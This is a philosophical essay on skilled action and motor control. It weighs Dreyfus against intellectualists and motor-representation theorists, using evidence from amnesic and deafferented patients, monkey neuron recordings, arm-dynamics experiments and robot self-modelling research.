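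Despite these objections, Dreyfus's claim about conscious experience still holds, at least for the details of movement. An absorbed expert often doesn't picture where her racket or her foot should end up. His claim about propositional content holds to the same extent. If the player can't state the angle of her racket or reason about it, we have no grounds for saying she has a belief about it. But she can usually say that she was trying to pass her opponent at the net, so the argument gives no reason to deny that she represented that goal propositionally. Other philosophers, including John McDowell, have argued that concepts and knowledge also guide much finer details of skilled movement.

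Dreyfus's claim about brain states is unsupported in the form he gave it. Freeman's theory describes how a brain could reach a practised result with its goal only implicit in its connections. It doesn't show that tennis players' brains work this way, and no description of what playing tennis feels like could show it either.

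## The case that skilled action is guided by represented goals

Philosophers who think that a tennis player represents where her shot should go have looked for evidence beyond experience, in amnesic patients and recordings from monkeys' brains. They disagree about whether the representation is a piece of knowledge or a state of the motor system that could never be a belief.

### Skill as knowledge of facts

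In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is so. Intellectualists deny this. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that a woman knows how to swim if there is some way of swimming that she knows to be a way for her to swim. That is knowledge of a fact, like knowing where the pool is, and the goal of swimming is part of the fact she knows.

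Stanley made a more modest claim about skill in a paper with the neuroscientist John Krakauer. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) divides motor skill into two parts. Knowledge lets a person select the right action, and practice then makes the action smoother and less variable. Stanley and Krakauer call this improvement motor acuity and compare it to how people get better at telling apart lines at slightly different angles. They accept that it may not require knowledge of facts.

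Stanley and Krakauer's argument starts from Aristotle's observation that a skilled person can make mistakes on purpose. Ryle gives the example of a clown who trips and tumbles like a clumsy person, but has rehearsed it and does it at the right moment. Seeing is different, because someone who looks at a table in good light can't simply decide not to believe it is there. Stanley and Krakauer explain the difference by saying that people exercise skills in intentional actions, and can do so at will because they know what they could do to begin. An archer, for example, knows that she could start by fitting an arrow to the bow. A sailor has to know different facts in a storm than in a calm.

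Deliberate mistakes are good evidence that something in a skilled person varies with what she is trying to do. The robot vacuum, with its one direction per tile, can't miss its dock on purpose. But showing that what varies is knowledge of a fact takes further argument, and many skilled people can't state the facts they supposedly know. Stanley and Krakauer reply with a boxer who can't describe how he fights left-handed opponents but can swing his fists and say "this is how you fight a southpaw". If that counts as putting his knowledge into words, nearly everyone can put their skills into words. If it doesn't, a lot of ordinary knowledge can't be put into words either. They also approve of the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's remark that knowing facts is having information and being able to use it to guide one's actions. By that standard, knowledge is rather easy to have, and the vacuum comes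 close to knowing the way to its dock.

### What H.M. learned

The best-known evidence against intellectualism comes from a patient, H.M. Surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he forgot events soon after they happened. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see what he was doing only in a mirror. He got better over three days, although each day he did not remember seeing the task before. *The intelligent reflex* (2019) recounts that researchers took results like this as evidence of a fundamental split between knowing-how and knowing-that.

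Stanley and Krakauer point out that H.M. received verbal instructions every time, and later studies suggest that this mattered. Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose use they couldn't work out by looking or experimenting. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only when someone explained the tools to them again each day. A tennis player who needed reminding what a racket was, and what the point of the game was, would not seem skilled. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that H.M. acquired acuity but not a skill.

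This fairly corrects the usual reading of H.M., but it weakens Dreyfus's view less than they suppose. They say that, on his view, an expert playing tennis is like H.M. doing mirror drawing. But Dreyfus never denied that beginners follow instructions, and H.M., who needed the task explained every morning, was in that respect always a beginner. A better test would be someone who lost the relevant knowledge after becoming an expert. H.M.'s case does show that the goal and the control of a movement can have different sources. He got the goal from that day's instructions but drew a steadier line because of practice he couldn't remember.

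Critics have also questioned the division between knowledge and skill. The commentary *Knowledge and skill* finds an apparent contradiction in the argument that skill depends on knowledge, because that argument relies on treating the two as independent kinds of thing.

### Starting a stroke and steering it

A tennis player's knowledge that tossing the ball up begins a serve might start the serve without helping to control it. Stanley and Krakauer reply that knowledge can affect an action at any time. For example, a player preparing a groundstroke may see where her opponent is standing and switch to a drop shot. They are right, but the example shows knowledge being used to choose between strokes, not to control the movement within one. They can't claim much more, because they attribute the fine precision of a movement to acuity.

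Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, also emphasise that knowledge depends on skill. An outfielder in baseball knows where a fly ball will land because he is skilled at fielding. According to Stanley and Krakauer, *Skill* develops the view that having a skill means being in a state that readily yields new knowledge to act on as situations change. This fits fast sport better than a stock of facts learned in advance, because the fielder can update his knowledge as the ball moves. It still doesn't explain how knowing where the ball will land enables him to move his glove there.

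The philosopher Carlotta Pavese, who holds that skill consists entirely of knowledge, has a more direct reply. It builds on a problem that Stanley and Williamson raised about their own account. Someone who can't ride a bicycle may watch a cyclist and know that *that* is a way for her to ride, without knowing how to ride. Stanley and Williamson said that she knows the right fact but doesn't grasp it under a "practical mode of presentation", which left open what such a mode might be. Pavese explains it by comparison with computer programs. A program enables a machine to multiply only if it breaks multiplication down into operations the machine can already perform. Similarly, a practical representation of a serve breaks it down into parts the player can already carry out. Knowledge in this form could guide the serve throughout, since it specifies each part.

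Pavese answers the objection by making knowledge much like a motor program. But as Cummins argued about the chess machine, a system can execute an instruction without believing anything. Pavese therefore has to show that the player *knows* what her practical representation specifies. If the representation never responds to evidence and she can't reason from it, it might guide her arm without being knowledge.

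### Pliers that work backwards

A motor representation is a representation in the motor system of an outcome or movement, in a format suited to controlling movement. In *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014) argue that some of these representations stand for outcomes, such as grasping a mug, and not just for joint angles and muscle contractions. Researchers can test this by changing the movement while keeping the outcome the same, or the reverse.

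Neuroscientists have compared similar movements with different goals, and different movements with the same goal, in monkeys, mostly in F5, an area at the front of the motor system. The review *Grasping actions and social interaction* reports that a typical hand neuron in F5 fires when the fingers move to grasp an object but not when they make similar movements to scratch. Neurons there also fire whether the monkey takes the object with its right hand, left hand or mouth.

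In those cases, though, different body parts make similar movements, since fingers and jaws both close on the food. Umiltà and colleagues (2008), in *When pliers become fingers in the monkey motor system*, separated the movement from the outcome more clearly. They trained monkeys to pick up food with ordinary pliers, which grip when the hand closes, and with reverse pliers, which grip when the hand opens. A neuron that controls hand closing should fire when the monkey grips with the ordinary pliers but not with the reverse ones. Instead, neurons that were active when the monkey grasped with its bare hand were also active when it grasped with either tool. Since the two tools required opposite hand movements, these neurons can't have been simply encoding what the fingers did. The researchers concluded that the motor areas are organised around goals.

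The neurons could plausibly encode the movement of the pliers' tips instead, since the tips close on the food whether the hand opens or closes. Arbib, Bonaiuto and colleagues (2009), in *Tool use and the distalization of the end-effector*, argue that using a tool shifts the end-effector, the part that does the work on the object, from the hand to the tool. They note that the findings they review remain consistent with F5 neurons encoding how the end-effector moves through space. If the neurons do encode this, the experiment would rule out a code for muscles without establishing a code for possession of the food. Both kinds of pliers also brought the monkey the same food, so part of the shared activity could reflect the reward it expected. A tool that gets hold of food without closing on it, such as a spike, would help separate these possibilities.

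Studies of people watching others use pliers have given mixed results. Researchers can stimulate a person's motor cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how strongly her hand muscles twitch, which indicates how ready they are to move. In *Grasping with Tools*, Cavallo and Becchio (2012) did this with people who were watching someone pick up an object with three types of pliers. The responses in the thumb and index finger followed the hand movements people saw, rather than the goal or the tool's movements. An earlier study had found an effect of the goal. Because the participants were watching rather than acting, these results don't count directly against the monkey recordings, but they suggest that the motor system tracks the details of movements as well as their outcomes.

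Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that the motor system also uses information about outcomes, as it must if F5 neurons are to represent them. Their argument starts from what the motor system has to accomplish. The best way to grip a heavy frying pan depends on whether one is about to carry it or empty it, so planning the grip requires some information about what comes next. During the movement, the motor system compares the action's predicted effects with its actual ones. A human hand can move in more than twenty independent ways, so predicting everything joint by joint would be very demanding, and working with outcomes would be simpler.

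This makes it plausible that the motor system uses outcome representations, but the argument is only that they would be useful. An intervention would be more convincing. If changing the activity of these neurons made a monkey aim for a different outcome and adjust its movements accordingly, it would be hard to deny that the activity represented the goal.

### How an intention finds the right movement

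Butterfill and Sinigaglia think these motor representations can't be intentions, because the two have different formats. A line on a map and a list of written directions can describe the same route, but they suit different purposes. For example, the line is easier to reverse.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia find evidence of a special motor format in imagination. Imagining yourself moving an object takes about as long as actually moving it, and awkward movements are harder to imagine. People asked whether a picture shows a left or a right hand make more mistakes when the hand's position would be uncomfortable to adopt. Rotated letters produce no such effect. In patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, performance doesn't differ between hands and letters. Since the patients saw the same pictures and did the same task as other people, Butterfill and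 Sinigaglia attribute the difference between the groups to the format people normally use for hands.

Intentions don't have the limits of motor representations. Someone can intend to cross seven different bridges in 48 hours without having decided which bridges, and it is hard to see how a motor representation could leave that open. Intentions can also serve as premises in reasoning, but motor representations can't. So a single action may involve two representations of its outcome, which need to agree even though their formats don't combine. Butterfill and Sinigaglia call this the interface problem.

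Butterfill and Sinigaglia imagine someone strapped to a spinning wheel that is about to plunge her into freezing water, with a lever to her right and a button to her left. She decides that the lever is the better bet and intends to pull it. Her motor system then has to represent reaching for, grasping and pulling that very lever, and this match with her intention can't be a matter of luck. Seeing the lever can't explain the match by itself, because she could see the lever and still choose the button. Perhaps something translates her intention into motor format, but they object that nobody knows how such a translation would work or even how to investigate it.

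They suggest that the intention points to the motor representation instead. If someone marks a route on a map and says "Follow this route!", the instruction doesn't need to describe the route, because the map shows it. Similarly, a person might rehearse an action in imagination and think "Do that!", where "that" refers to whatever action the motor representation specifies. Once she has acquired a concept this way, she can use it later without rehearsing. An intention to grasp the lever would then agree with the motor representation of grasping because the motor representation helps to determine what she means by "grasp".

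Butterfill and Sinigaglia's proposal explains how intentions and motor representations can have matching contents. It may not explain how the right movement comes about, since somebody who hears "Follow this route!" still has to read the map. Elisabeth Pacherie and Myrto Mylopoulos argue that the proposal doesn't solve the problem. They add motor schemas between the two. These schemas are stored outlines of familiar actions, general enough to connect with a concept and structured enough for the motor system to fill in the details. This seems closer to a mechanism, but it accepts some of the translation that Butterfill and Sinigaglia hoped to avoid.

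### Control in layers

Pacherie had already divided intention into three levels. A player forms a distal intention in advance, such as to attack more in the second set. A proximal intention, such as to go to the net behind this serve, fits that plan to the current situation. A motor intention, or M-intention, specifies the movement in detail while she makes it. Each level has its own goal and time scale, from hours down to fractions of a second. An intention at one level can therefore fail or change without affecting the others, as when a player misses the ball but keeps her plan, or drops the plan but plays the same stroke.

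The lowest level is the hardest to defend as a kind of intention. *Motor Intentions* describes Pacherie's 2006 account as holding that whenever a motor representation guides an action, the agent has an M-intention that represents the action in the same detail. The paper argues that some M-intentions violate the constraints that intentions should meet, and it reserves the term "motor intention" for a narrower set that meets them. Butterfill and Sinigaglia would go further and deny that any motor representation is an intention. But both sides accept that the detailed states exist and guide movement.

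Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain think that practice makes the lower levels of control largely automatic, which frees the expert to concentrate on strategy. An experienced driver, for example, can stop thinking about the clutch and watch for a lorry that may be about to pull out. They add that experts need more strategic control as conditions get harder. If so, easy laboratory tasks will tend to make expertise look more automatic than it is. Kaplan's chess games are harder for them to explain, since his play still looked strategic while he was adding numbers. They could reply that he was the stronger player and perhaps had attention to spare.

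Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, argues against the idea that the best performances are effortless and thoughtless. In *Thought in Action* (2016), she draws on her own career and on athletes' and performers' accounts of theirs to argue that experts often think about what they are doing and perform better as a result. She also criticizes experiments in which attention to movement harms expert performance, because they may direct people's attention to things they would not normally attend to. *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport* (Toner, 2014) supports this view by showing that elite performers use knowledge of facts when they try to correct movement patterns in training and when they plan during their pre-performance routines.

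Much of this thinking happens in training or between points, so it isn't evidence about what controls the stroke itself. Gehrman and Schwenkler note that Dreyfus also allowed for some of it in difficult or unfamiliar conditions. But he treated such conditions as exceptions, and they are a large part of a professional's job because opponents try to make the next shot difficult.

### McDowell and the place of concepts

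In a 2005 lecture, Dreyfus criticized John McDowell, who had argued in *Mind and World* that conceptual capacities are already at work in experience. McDowell meant capacities that a person can also use in active thinking, where she can ask whether she has good reasons. Dreyfus thought this account might fit a spectator but not a player absorbed in the game, who responds to the situation directly.

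McDowell answered that concepts can operate even while a person is completely absorbed in what she is doing, and that Dreyfus was assuming they operate only when she steps back and reflects. A player returning a serve doesn't need to think "I am returning the serve", but she is doing it for a reason and could say what she was doing if asked. Dreyfus replied that she has to stop being absorbed to answer, so her answer doesn't show that concepts were operating while she played. He liked to quote the basketball player Larry Bird, who said that he had often passed the ball and only realised it a moment or so later.

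Bird's remark counts against the view that a player always knows what he is doing while he does it. It is less of a problem for McDowell, who could say that Bird recognises the pass as something he had reason to make. But McDowell's claim is about what kind of agent can act for reasons, and he doesn't base it on finding an internal state that selects movements. He could be right about tennis players whether or not their brains contain goal representations.

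### Representations made for action

Michael Wheeler, who shares much of Dreyfus's outlook, has defended a middle position that uses action-oriented representations. These represent the world in terms of what the agent can do from her own position for the task at hand. An ordinary map shows where a door is, and anyone can use it for any purpose. An action-oriented representation might be "go left here to get out". It has little use outside that task, but it still carries information that guides her actions.

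Cappuccio and Wheeler, in *Ground-Level Intelligence*, agree with Dreyfus that rules alone can't explain how people respond to what is relevant. If an agent needs a rule to decide which of her rules apply, she will need another rule to decide whether that one applies, and so on without end. But Cappuccio and Wheeler distinguish acting well within a situation from switching between situations, and they doubt that Dreyfus can explain the switching without representations.

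They also discuss Erik Rietveld's opposing argument that both abilities come from a single sensitivity to one's whole situation. Rietveld points to a disorder called utilisation behaviour, in which patients carry out whatever actions nearby objects prompt. A patient who sees an unmade bed may start making it, even in someone else's house. Rietveld thinks the patient is no longer sensitive to the wider situation, which leads other people to leave the bed alone. But a visitor may also leave it alone because she came to do something else, and that reason seems very much like a goal.

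Cappuccio and Wheeler's main example is King George VI, who repeated tongue twisters before his wartime broadcast to control his stammer. They argue that such routines refer to a favourable situation that doesn't exist yet and help to bring it about. If that is right, the king met the absence condition, since he was preparing for a fluent speech while nothing in the room indicated one. But a routine can improve a later performance without referring to it. Stretching before a race loosens a runner's legs whether or not anything in her represents running, and the tongue twisters might have worked in a similar way. The king certainly had a reason for repeating them, which he could have explained.

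### Where the disagreement with Dreyfus is real

Butterfill and Sinigaglia contradict Dreyfus most directly. According to Gehrman and Schwenkler, one of Dreyfus's theses in his 2005 lecture was that skilled action doesn't depend on any psychologically mediated causal chain from input to response. If a motor representation of an outcome guides a movement, it is a link in such a chain. It wouldn't help Dreyfus to reply that the player is unaware of the representation or can't reason from it, because he also denied that there were representations in the brain. The pliers experiment is evidence that internal states do specify outcomes and guide skilled movement, although it doesn't settle whether the outcome is "food in hand" or "tips closed".

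The layered accounts contradict him about how much experts control deliberately. That is also a factual question, and the answer probably varies by skill.

Much of the dispute over intellectualism is about words. Dreyfus's expert sees what needs to be achieved and how to achieve it. Stanley and Krakauer can call that knowledge, since they don't require her to be able to put it into words. Dreyfus would not call it knowledge, because she isn't applying a rule. They could agree on every movement she makes and still disagree about this. Their substantive disagreement is over whether she could keep her skill if she lost her knowledge of the game. H.M.'s case doesn't resolve that, because he never had the skill to begin with.

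## Whether skilled movement needs a representation of the body's position

Even if a tennis player represents where her shot should go, she may not represent where her arm is. She doesn't look at her elbow when she serves, and few players could say what angle it was at when they hit the ball. But the same muscle contractions move the racket to a different place if her elbow starts straight rather than bent, so her arm's position must affect what she does.

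The claim that skilled movement needs no representation of the body's position can mean that we needn't be *aware* of where our limbs are. It can also mean that the nervous system needs no explicit *estimate* of their position, such as a distinct state that stands for "elbow at 70 degrees". Or it can mean that control needs no *information* about their position at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bodily Awareness* separates awareness from information, assuming that action requires detailed information about the limbs and asking whether that information has to reach awareness. Position information can also affect movement without an explicit estimate. A sprung door pushes back harder the further someone opens it, so its position affects how it moves, but nothing in the door measures the angle.

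### What Schneider could and couldn't do

We can usually tell where our limbs are with our eyes shut because of proprioception, a sense that depends on nerves in the muscles, joints and skin. Researchers distinguish body image from body schema. A person's body image consists of her perceptions of her body and her beliefs and attitudes about it. Her body schema consists of the largely unconscious capacities that regulate her posture and movement. A dancer uses her body image when she checks in the mirror whether her shoulders are level. If she reaches for a high shelf, her body schema tightens her calves to stop her from falling. Some researchers define the body schema as a representation of where the parts of the body are, but that would settle by definition whether movement needs one.

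Merleau-Ponty, from whom Dreyfus took the idea of maximal grip, thought that skilled movement involves its own kind of understanding of where things are. His main evidence was Johann Schneider, a German soldier hit in the back of the head by mine splinters in 1915. Schneider could reportedly grasp his nose but not point to it. *Merleau-Ponty on the Body* (Kelly, 2002) quotes Merleau-Ponty's observation that Schneider's hand went quickly to the spot where a mosquito was stinging him. Merleau-Ponty concluded that a person can know where his nose is in more than one way.

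The original case reports are more complicated. *Motor Intentionality and the Case of Schneider* (Jensen, 2009) reports that a blindfolded Schneider could neither point to his nose nor grasp it in the normal, immediate way when an experimenter asked him to, though in daily life he took out his handkerchief and blew his nose much as anyone would. His neurologist, Kurt Goldstein, therefore distinguished habitual movements from arbitrary movements on request, rather than simply grasping from pointing. When Goldstein asked him to draw a circle in the air, Schneider moved his whole body, gradually narrowed the movement to his arm, and waved it about until he recognised part of a circle, which he then promptly completed.

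Jensen also finds that Merleau-Ponty uses the case in two incompatible ways, as an example of pure bodily understanding, because Schneider's habits survive, and as an example of its loss. The neurologist Georg Goldenberg dismissed the reports on Schneider as the work of overenthusiastic scientists and a patient eager to please them. Jensen finds this unconvincing, partly because Schneider may have recovered by the time later doctors failed to confirm the findings.

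Kelly adds a better-documented patient, D.F., who had carbon monoxide poisoning. She couldn't describe the angle of a slot or turn another slot to match it, but when she posted a card through it, her hand began to rotate correctly as soon as it started moving. The case supports Merleau-Ponty's point about awareness without relying on Schneider, although the slot isn't part of her body. Neither patient shows that movement can do without information about position. Schneider's hand reached his nose from wherever it started, so something in him must have varied with the hand's position. As Webber suggested, that may have been a representation he could use only for grasping.

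### A man who has to watch himself move

At 19, Ian Waterman lost touch and proprioception from the neck down after a viral infection. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* reports that his motor nerves still worked but that at first he couldn't move in any controlled way. Over about three years, he taught himself to move again by watching his limbs and planning each action. He still has to think about every movement, and even about sitting. A head cold can send him to bed because he can't move if he can't think. According to an article from the American Psychological Association, he falls to the floor if the lights go out unexpectedly and can't get up until they come back on.

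In *Body Image and Body Schema in a Deafferented Subject*, Gallagher and Cole (1995) argued that Waterman had lost most of his body schema and was using his body image in its place. If so, he does need to be aware of where his limbs are, but we can infer little from this about what other people need. The effort he has to make shows how much of their movement other people control unconsciously.

His case is much stronger evidence that standing and walking require information about the limbs. His muscles could contract as well as before, and he had 19 years of practice at both skills, but he couldn't do either until he found another source of that information. If practised commands could work without it, he should have kept at least his old habits.

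He can make some simpler movements without seeing them. *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* tested how well he could bend his wrist back and forth out of sight. With his forearm held still and his hand clear of other objects, he appeared to have no awareness of his hand's position. The study found evidence that he controlled these movements partly by aiming for a position and partly by setting how far to move. McNeill, Quaeghebeur and Duncan (2010) write in *IW* that without vision he would know that he had willed his hands to move but not where they were. He may still have some information about his posture, since *The importance of visual control and biomechanics* notes that he can sense temperature and muscle fatigue, which give slight clues to it, but neither would help much in timing a wrist movement.

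People without proprioception may not all have to control movement consciously. Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues (2021), in *Perception of body shape and size without touch or proprioception*, compared Waterman with KS, a woman born without either sense. The University of Birmingham reports that KS judged her hand to be wider and shorter than it is, much as people with normal sensation do, while Waterman was much more accurate. The researchers think he has learned to deliberately monitor what he sees, whereas KS uses vision more intuitively. Perhaps a child who lacks both senses can develop a body schema from vision. But with only one person of each kind, we can't separate the effect of age at onset from other differences between them.

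### Muscles as springs

The case of Waterman's wrist raises the question of how a limb could reach the right place when the brain has no information about the limb's position. The equilibrium-point hypothesis offers an answer based on the mechanics of muscle.

The biceps bends the elbow and the triceps straightens it. A contracted muscle behaves somewhat like a spring, pulling harder the more it is stretched, so the elbow settles at the angle where the two pulls balance. The brain can move the forearm by changing how strongly the muscles contract, which changes that angle. If something knocks the forearm aside, the imbalance between the two pulls moves it back.

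Let *k*₁ and *k*₂ be the stiffnesses of the two muscles, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the angles to which each would pull the elbow if it acted alone. The elbow settles at

θ\* = (*k*₁θ₁ + *k*₂θ₂) / (*k*₁ + *k*₂)

Suppose the biceps alone would bend the elbow to 120 degrees and the triceps alone would straighten it to zero. If they are equally stiff, the elbow settles at 60 degrees. If the biceps is three times as stiff, it settles at 90. The elbow's starting angle doesn't affect where it settles, so the brain could send the same command from any starting position.

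Andres Polit and Emilio Bizzi tested this idea with three monkeys. They trained the monkeys to point the forearm at a target, without seeing the arm, and hold it there for about a second. They then cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from the arm. When they sometimes pushed the forearm out of place just before a movement began, it still went to the target. With a command such as "bend another 30 degrees", the forearm would have missed by the distance they had pushed it.

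Bizzi, Accornero and colleagues (1984) showed in *Posture control and trajectory formation during arm movement* that the balance point, the position where the forces on the arm cancel out, moves gradually during a movement. When they drove a monkey's forearm straight to the target at the start of a movement, it went part of the way back toward its starting position before returning to the target. So the brain specifies more than the arm's final position.

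When Polit and Bizzi changed the usual position of the arm apparatus relative to the body, the monkeys without sensation missed the target, while intact monkeys soon compensated. The monkeys without sensation could reach a given elbow angle without information about the arm, but they needed that information to choose the right angle, because the angle that points at a target depends on where the upper arm is.

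A more influential version of the hypothesis, from Anatol Feldman, uses reflexes as well. Mangalam and Stergiou (2026), in *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited*, set out how it works. The brain sets a threshold length, λ, for each muscle. If the muscle's actual length, *l*, exceeds the threshold, signals from the muscle make it contract in proportion to the excess:

*A* = max(*l* − λ, 0)

The threshold works much like the thermostat's dial. It is a separate setting that determines where the limb goes. The brain can change it without estimating where the limb is, because a reflex loop through the spinal cord responds to the difference between the limb's actual position and the threshold. On this theory, the nervous system constantly uses information about position, but the brain explicitly represents only the posture it is aiming for.

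Mangalam and Stergiou object that this merely moves the problem, and they make the same complaint about the main rival theory. Before the arm can reach around an obstacle to a coffee cup, something has to find the cup, work out which joint angles would put the hand there, and choose thresholds that keep the arm clear of the obstacle. They think the hypothesis captures slow movements of single joints but not flexible movements of the whole body. They are right that it doesn't explain where the thresholds come from. But choosing a series of postures may be much easier than calculating the force in every muscle throughout a reach, so moving the problem could be progress.

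### A push that isn't there any more

The rival theory is that the brain learns internal models of how motor commands relate to movements. An inverse model computes the commands that would produce a desired movement, while a forward model predicts the sensory feedback that will follow a command.

To look for such learning, Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, had eight people hold the handle of a light robot arm and move a cursor to targets ten centimetres away. At first the robot's motors were off, and people's hands moved in nearly straight lines. Then the motors began to push with a force that depended on the hand's velocity, **v**:

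**f** = *B***v**

With the chosen values of *B*, a hand moving sideways at half a metre per second met a force of about 7.5 newtons, roughly the weight of three-quarters of a litre of water. Much of this force acted at right angles to the movement. It was zero when the hand was still, so people couldn't feel it before they moved. Their hands swerved off course and hooked back towards the target. Over the course of 1,000 movements in the field, their paths became nearly straight again.

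The researchers also turned the force off during a few movements chosen at random. In those movements the hand swerved the opposite way, and it swerved further as practice went on. Let **u** be the push that would take the hand straight to the target with the motors off. With the motors on, the robot adds a force *B***v**, so the total is **u** + *B***v** and the hand goes off course. Someone who has learned to expect the extra force pushes with **u** − *B***v** to cancel it. When the motors are off, the −*B***v** remains and drives the hand off course in the opposite direction.

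She could also have kept her hand on a straighter path by tensing her whole arm, but a tense arm resists pushes in either direction, so removing the force would not have produced an opposite error. Only reacting to errors as they occurred would not have produced one either, because once the force was gone there was no error to react to. She must have been pushing against a force she had learned to expect.

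The learning also carried over to positions people hadn't practised. After training with the hand on one side, they showed the opposite errors on the other side too. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi conclude that people hadn't learned a table pairing each state they had visited with a force, as the robot vacuum's list pairs tiles with directions. The pattern of transfer suggested that they had learned the forces in terms of their joints and muscles rather than the hand's position in space. They didn't seem to notice that they were adapting, and by the end many said they no longer felt the force.

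The match between the two kinds of error may be less exact than this explanation implies. *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?* calculated that standard models predict errors that nearly mirror the original ones, and found that the movements of 22 participants didn't fit that prediction. People might partly learn to aim to one side of the target, which would also send the hand the wrong way once the force was gone. Their aim would still reflect something they had learned about the force. Supporters of the equilibrium-point hypothesis have also described how people could compensate for a load by adjusting balance points, without calculating forces.

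The experiment is good evidence that people learn how a push will affect the arm, but weaker evidence that the brain keeps an explicit estimate of the arm's position. In Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi's simulation of the errors, the learned push depends on the hand's planned velocity, and springy muscles counter any departure from the plan. That controller combines an internal model with much of what the other school proposed.

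Evidence from within a single movement comes closer to showing that the brain uses up-to-date information about the arm. In *A Very Fast Time Scale of Human Motor Adaptation*, a force acted on participants' hands as they moved toward a point two-thirds of the way along the path. Between that point and the target, their hands veered in a mirror image of the force's earlier effect. The researchers interpret this as evidence that people revise their internal models before the movement is over. Such a revision would require information about what has just happened to the arm, but that information need not be a position estimate that other parts of the brain could use.

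### How stiff is a moving arm?

The equilibrium-point hypothesis is simplest if the balance point moves smoothly from start to finish and pulls the arm along. Whether that would work depends on the arm's stiffness. A soft spring has to stretch a long way to pull hard, so the balance point of a soft arm would have to move far ahead of the hand to get it moving, then drop behind to slow it down.

In *Human arm stiffness and equilibrium-point trajectory during multi-joint movement*, Gomi and Kawato (1997) built a machine to briefly jolt a person's arm in the middle of a reach. They estimated the arm's stiffness from its response and used that to infer how its balance point had moved. The balance point moved very differently from the hand, and its speed rose and fell in a different pattern. A brain that sent such complicated commands would have to take the arm's dynamics into account, so they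 concluded that it "needs to acquire some internal models".

Gribble, Ostry and colleagues (1998) challenged this kind of calculation in *Are Complex Control Signals Required for Human Arm Movement?* They simulated an arm with two joints and six muscles and moved its balance point in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulated arm showed stiffness patterns like those Gomi and Kawato had measured. When Gribble and colleagues applied Gomi and Kawato's calculation to the simulated arm, they got a complicated path for the balance point, although the command had been simple. The calculation was wrong because it treated muscle as simpler than it is.

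This is a strong objection to the inference, because in the simulation we know the true command. But the simulation doesn't show that human brains send simple commands, and its simulated muscles relied partly on measurements from cats. Gribble and colleagues accept that their controller has to take account of muscle forces and the geometry of the arm when it chooses thresholds, but it doesn't need to solve the full equations of the arm's motion. So the two schools disagree mainly about how much the brain has to know about the arm.

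### Robots that learn their own bodies

With robots, researchers know what information a controller receives. Many robot arms have a sensor in each joint, and engineers often feed its readings to the policy along with camera images. Such a policy receives an explicit estimate of the arm's position from the start. Its success can't show whether it needed one, or whether training would have produced one. (Some policies also become tied to particular coordinates in the workspace, which is a different problem.)

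Other robots have had to work out what their bodies are like. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. The robot generated several models of its own structure that fitted the result, then chose another movement for which the models predicted different results. After enough of these tests, it used its best model to plan how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, it revised the model and found a different gait.

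More recent robots learn from cameras. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) describes a humanoid that starts without a blueprint of its body or any information about which body in view is its own. It identifies its own body by checking which one's shape fits the readings from its 29 joints. It then learns which points in space its body will occupy in any posture, and uses this to reach for things and avoid collisions. Learning from images can be fragile. The self-modelling method tested in *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) was designed for clean outlines of the robot against a white background, and it needed noise removal and a way of picking the robot out of the scene before it could be used in cluttered scenes.

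Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, point out that most visual self-models leave the joints implicit, and that a model can match a robot's appearance but have its joints in the wrong places. Their model specifies where each joint's axis lies. On a real six-jointed arm, it predicted the position of the arm's tip with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated version of the arm's standard model. Because the joints are explicit, an engineer can also use the model to calculate positions outside the range of its training data. But to reach for things, the real arm still needed an external marker-tracking system, so an accurate model of its body didn't replace information about where the arm was.

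A different method does without joint sensors. *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks* (2024), which came out as a journal article in 2025, trains a network to look at a camera image and predict how each point on the robot would move if the motor commands changed slightly. For a point **x** and a small change in commands δ**u**, the predicted movement is

δ**x** = *J*(**x**, image) δ**u**

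where *J*, the Jacobian, says how strongly each motor moves that point, and in which direction. To make a movement, the controller looks for the commands whose predicted effects come closest to it. This worked on rigid arms and on soft robots, which are hard to describe in terms of joint angles at all. Training required video from several viewpoints, but afterwards one camera was enough.

Like Waterman, the Jacobian robot uses sight in place of proprioception. It doesn't need measurements of its joint angles, but it does need to see its body, and the method fails if the image doesn't show how the body will respond to commands. The method also recovers the robot's three-dimensional shape from the image, so it does represent the body it controls. These machines show that self-models are useful, but not that control requires them. Machines that walk downhill with no motors or sensors are an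 obvious reason to doubt that it does.

### From a held posture to a serve

How much the nervous system has to represent depends on the movement. Someone holding her arm still while a friend nudges it can rely on springy muscles and reflexes, which respond to the arm's position without an explicit estimate of it. A brief movement of one joint from a familiar posture, as with Polit and Bizzi's monkeys, may not even require sensory information about the joint. But if the rest of the body can start in different positions, as it nearly always can in sport, the nervous system needs information about those positions to choose the right command.

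Fast movements, such as a serve, give the best reason to posit an explicit estimate of the body's position. Gribble and colleagues allow 25 milliseconds for a reflex, and signals that go through the brain take longer. A hand moving at five metres per second travels more than twelve centimetres in 25 milliseconds, so sensory signals always lag behind the arm's actual position. A forward model could make up for the delay by using the commands already sent to predict where the arm is now. Bhushan and Shadmehr (1999), in *Computational nature of human adaptive control during learning of reaching movements*, cite studies suggesting that people make such predictions. For instance, when someone holds a small object between her fingers, her grip tightens in step with the load, as it could if she anticipated the load instead of waiting for the object to slip.

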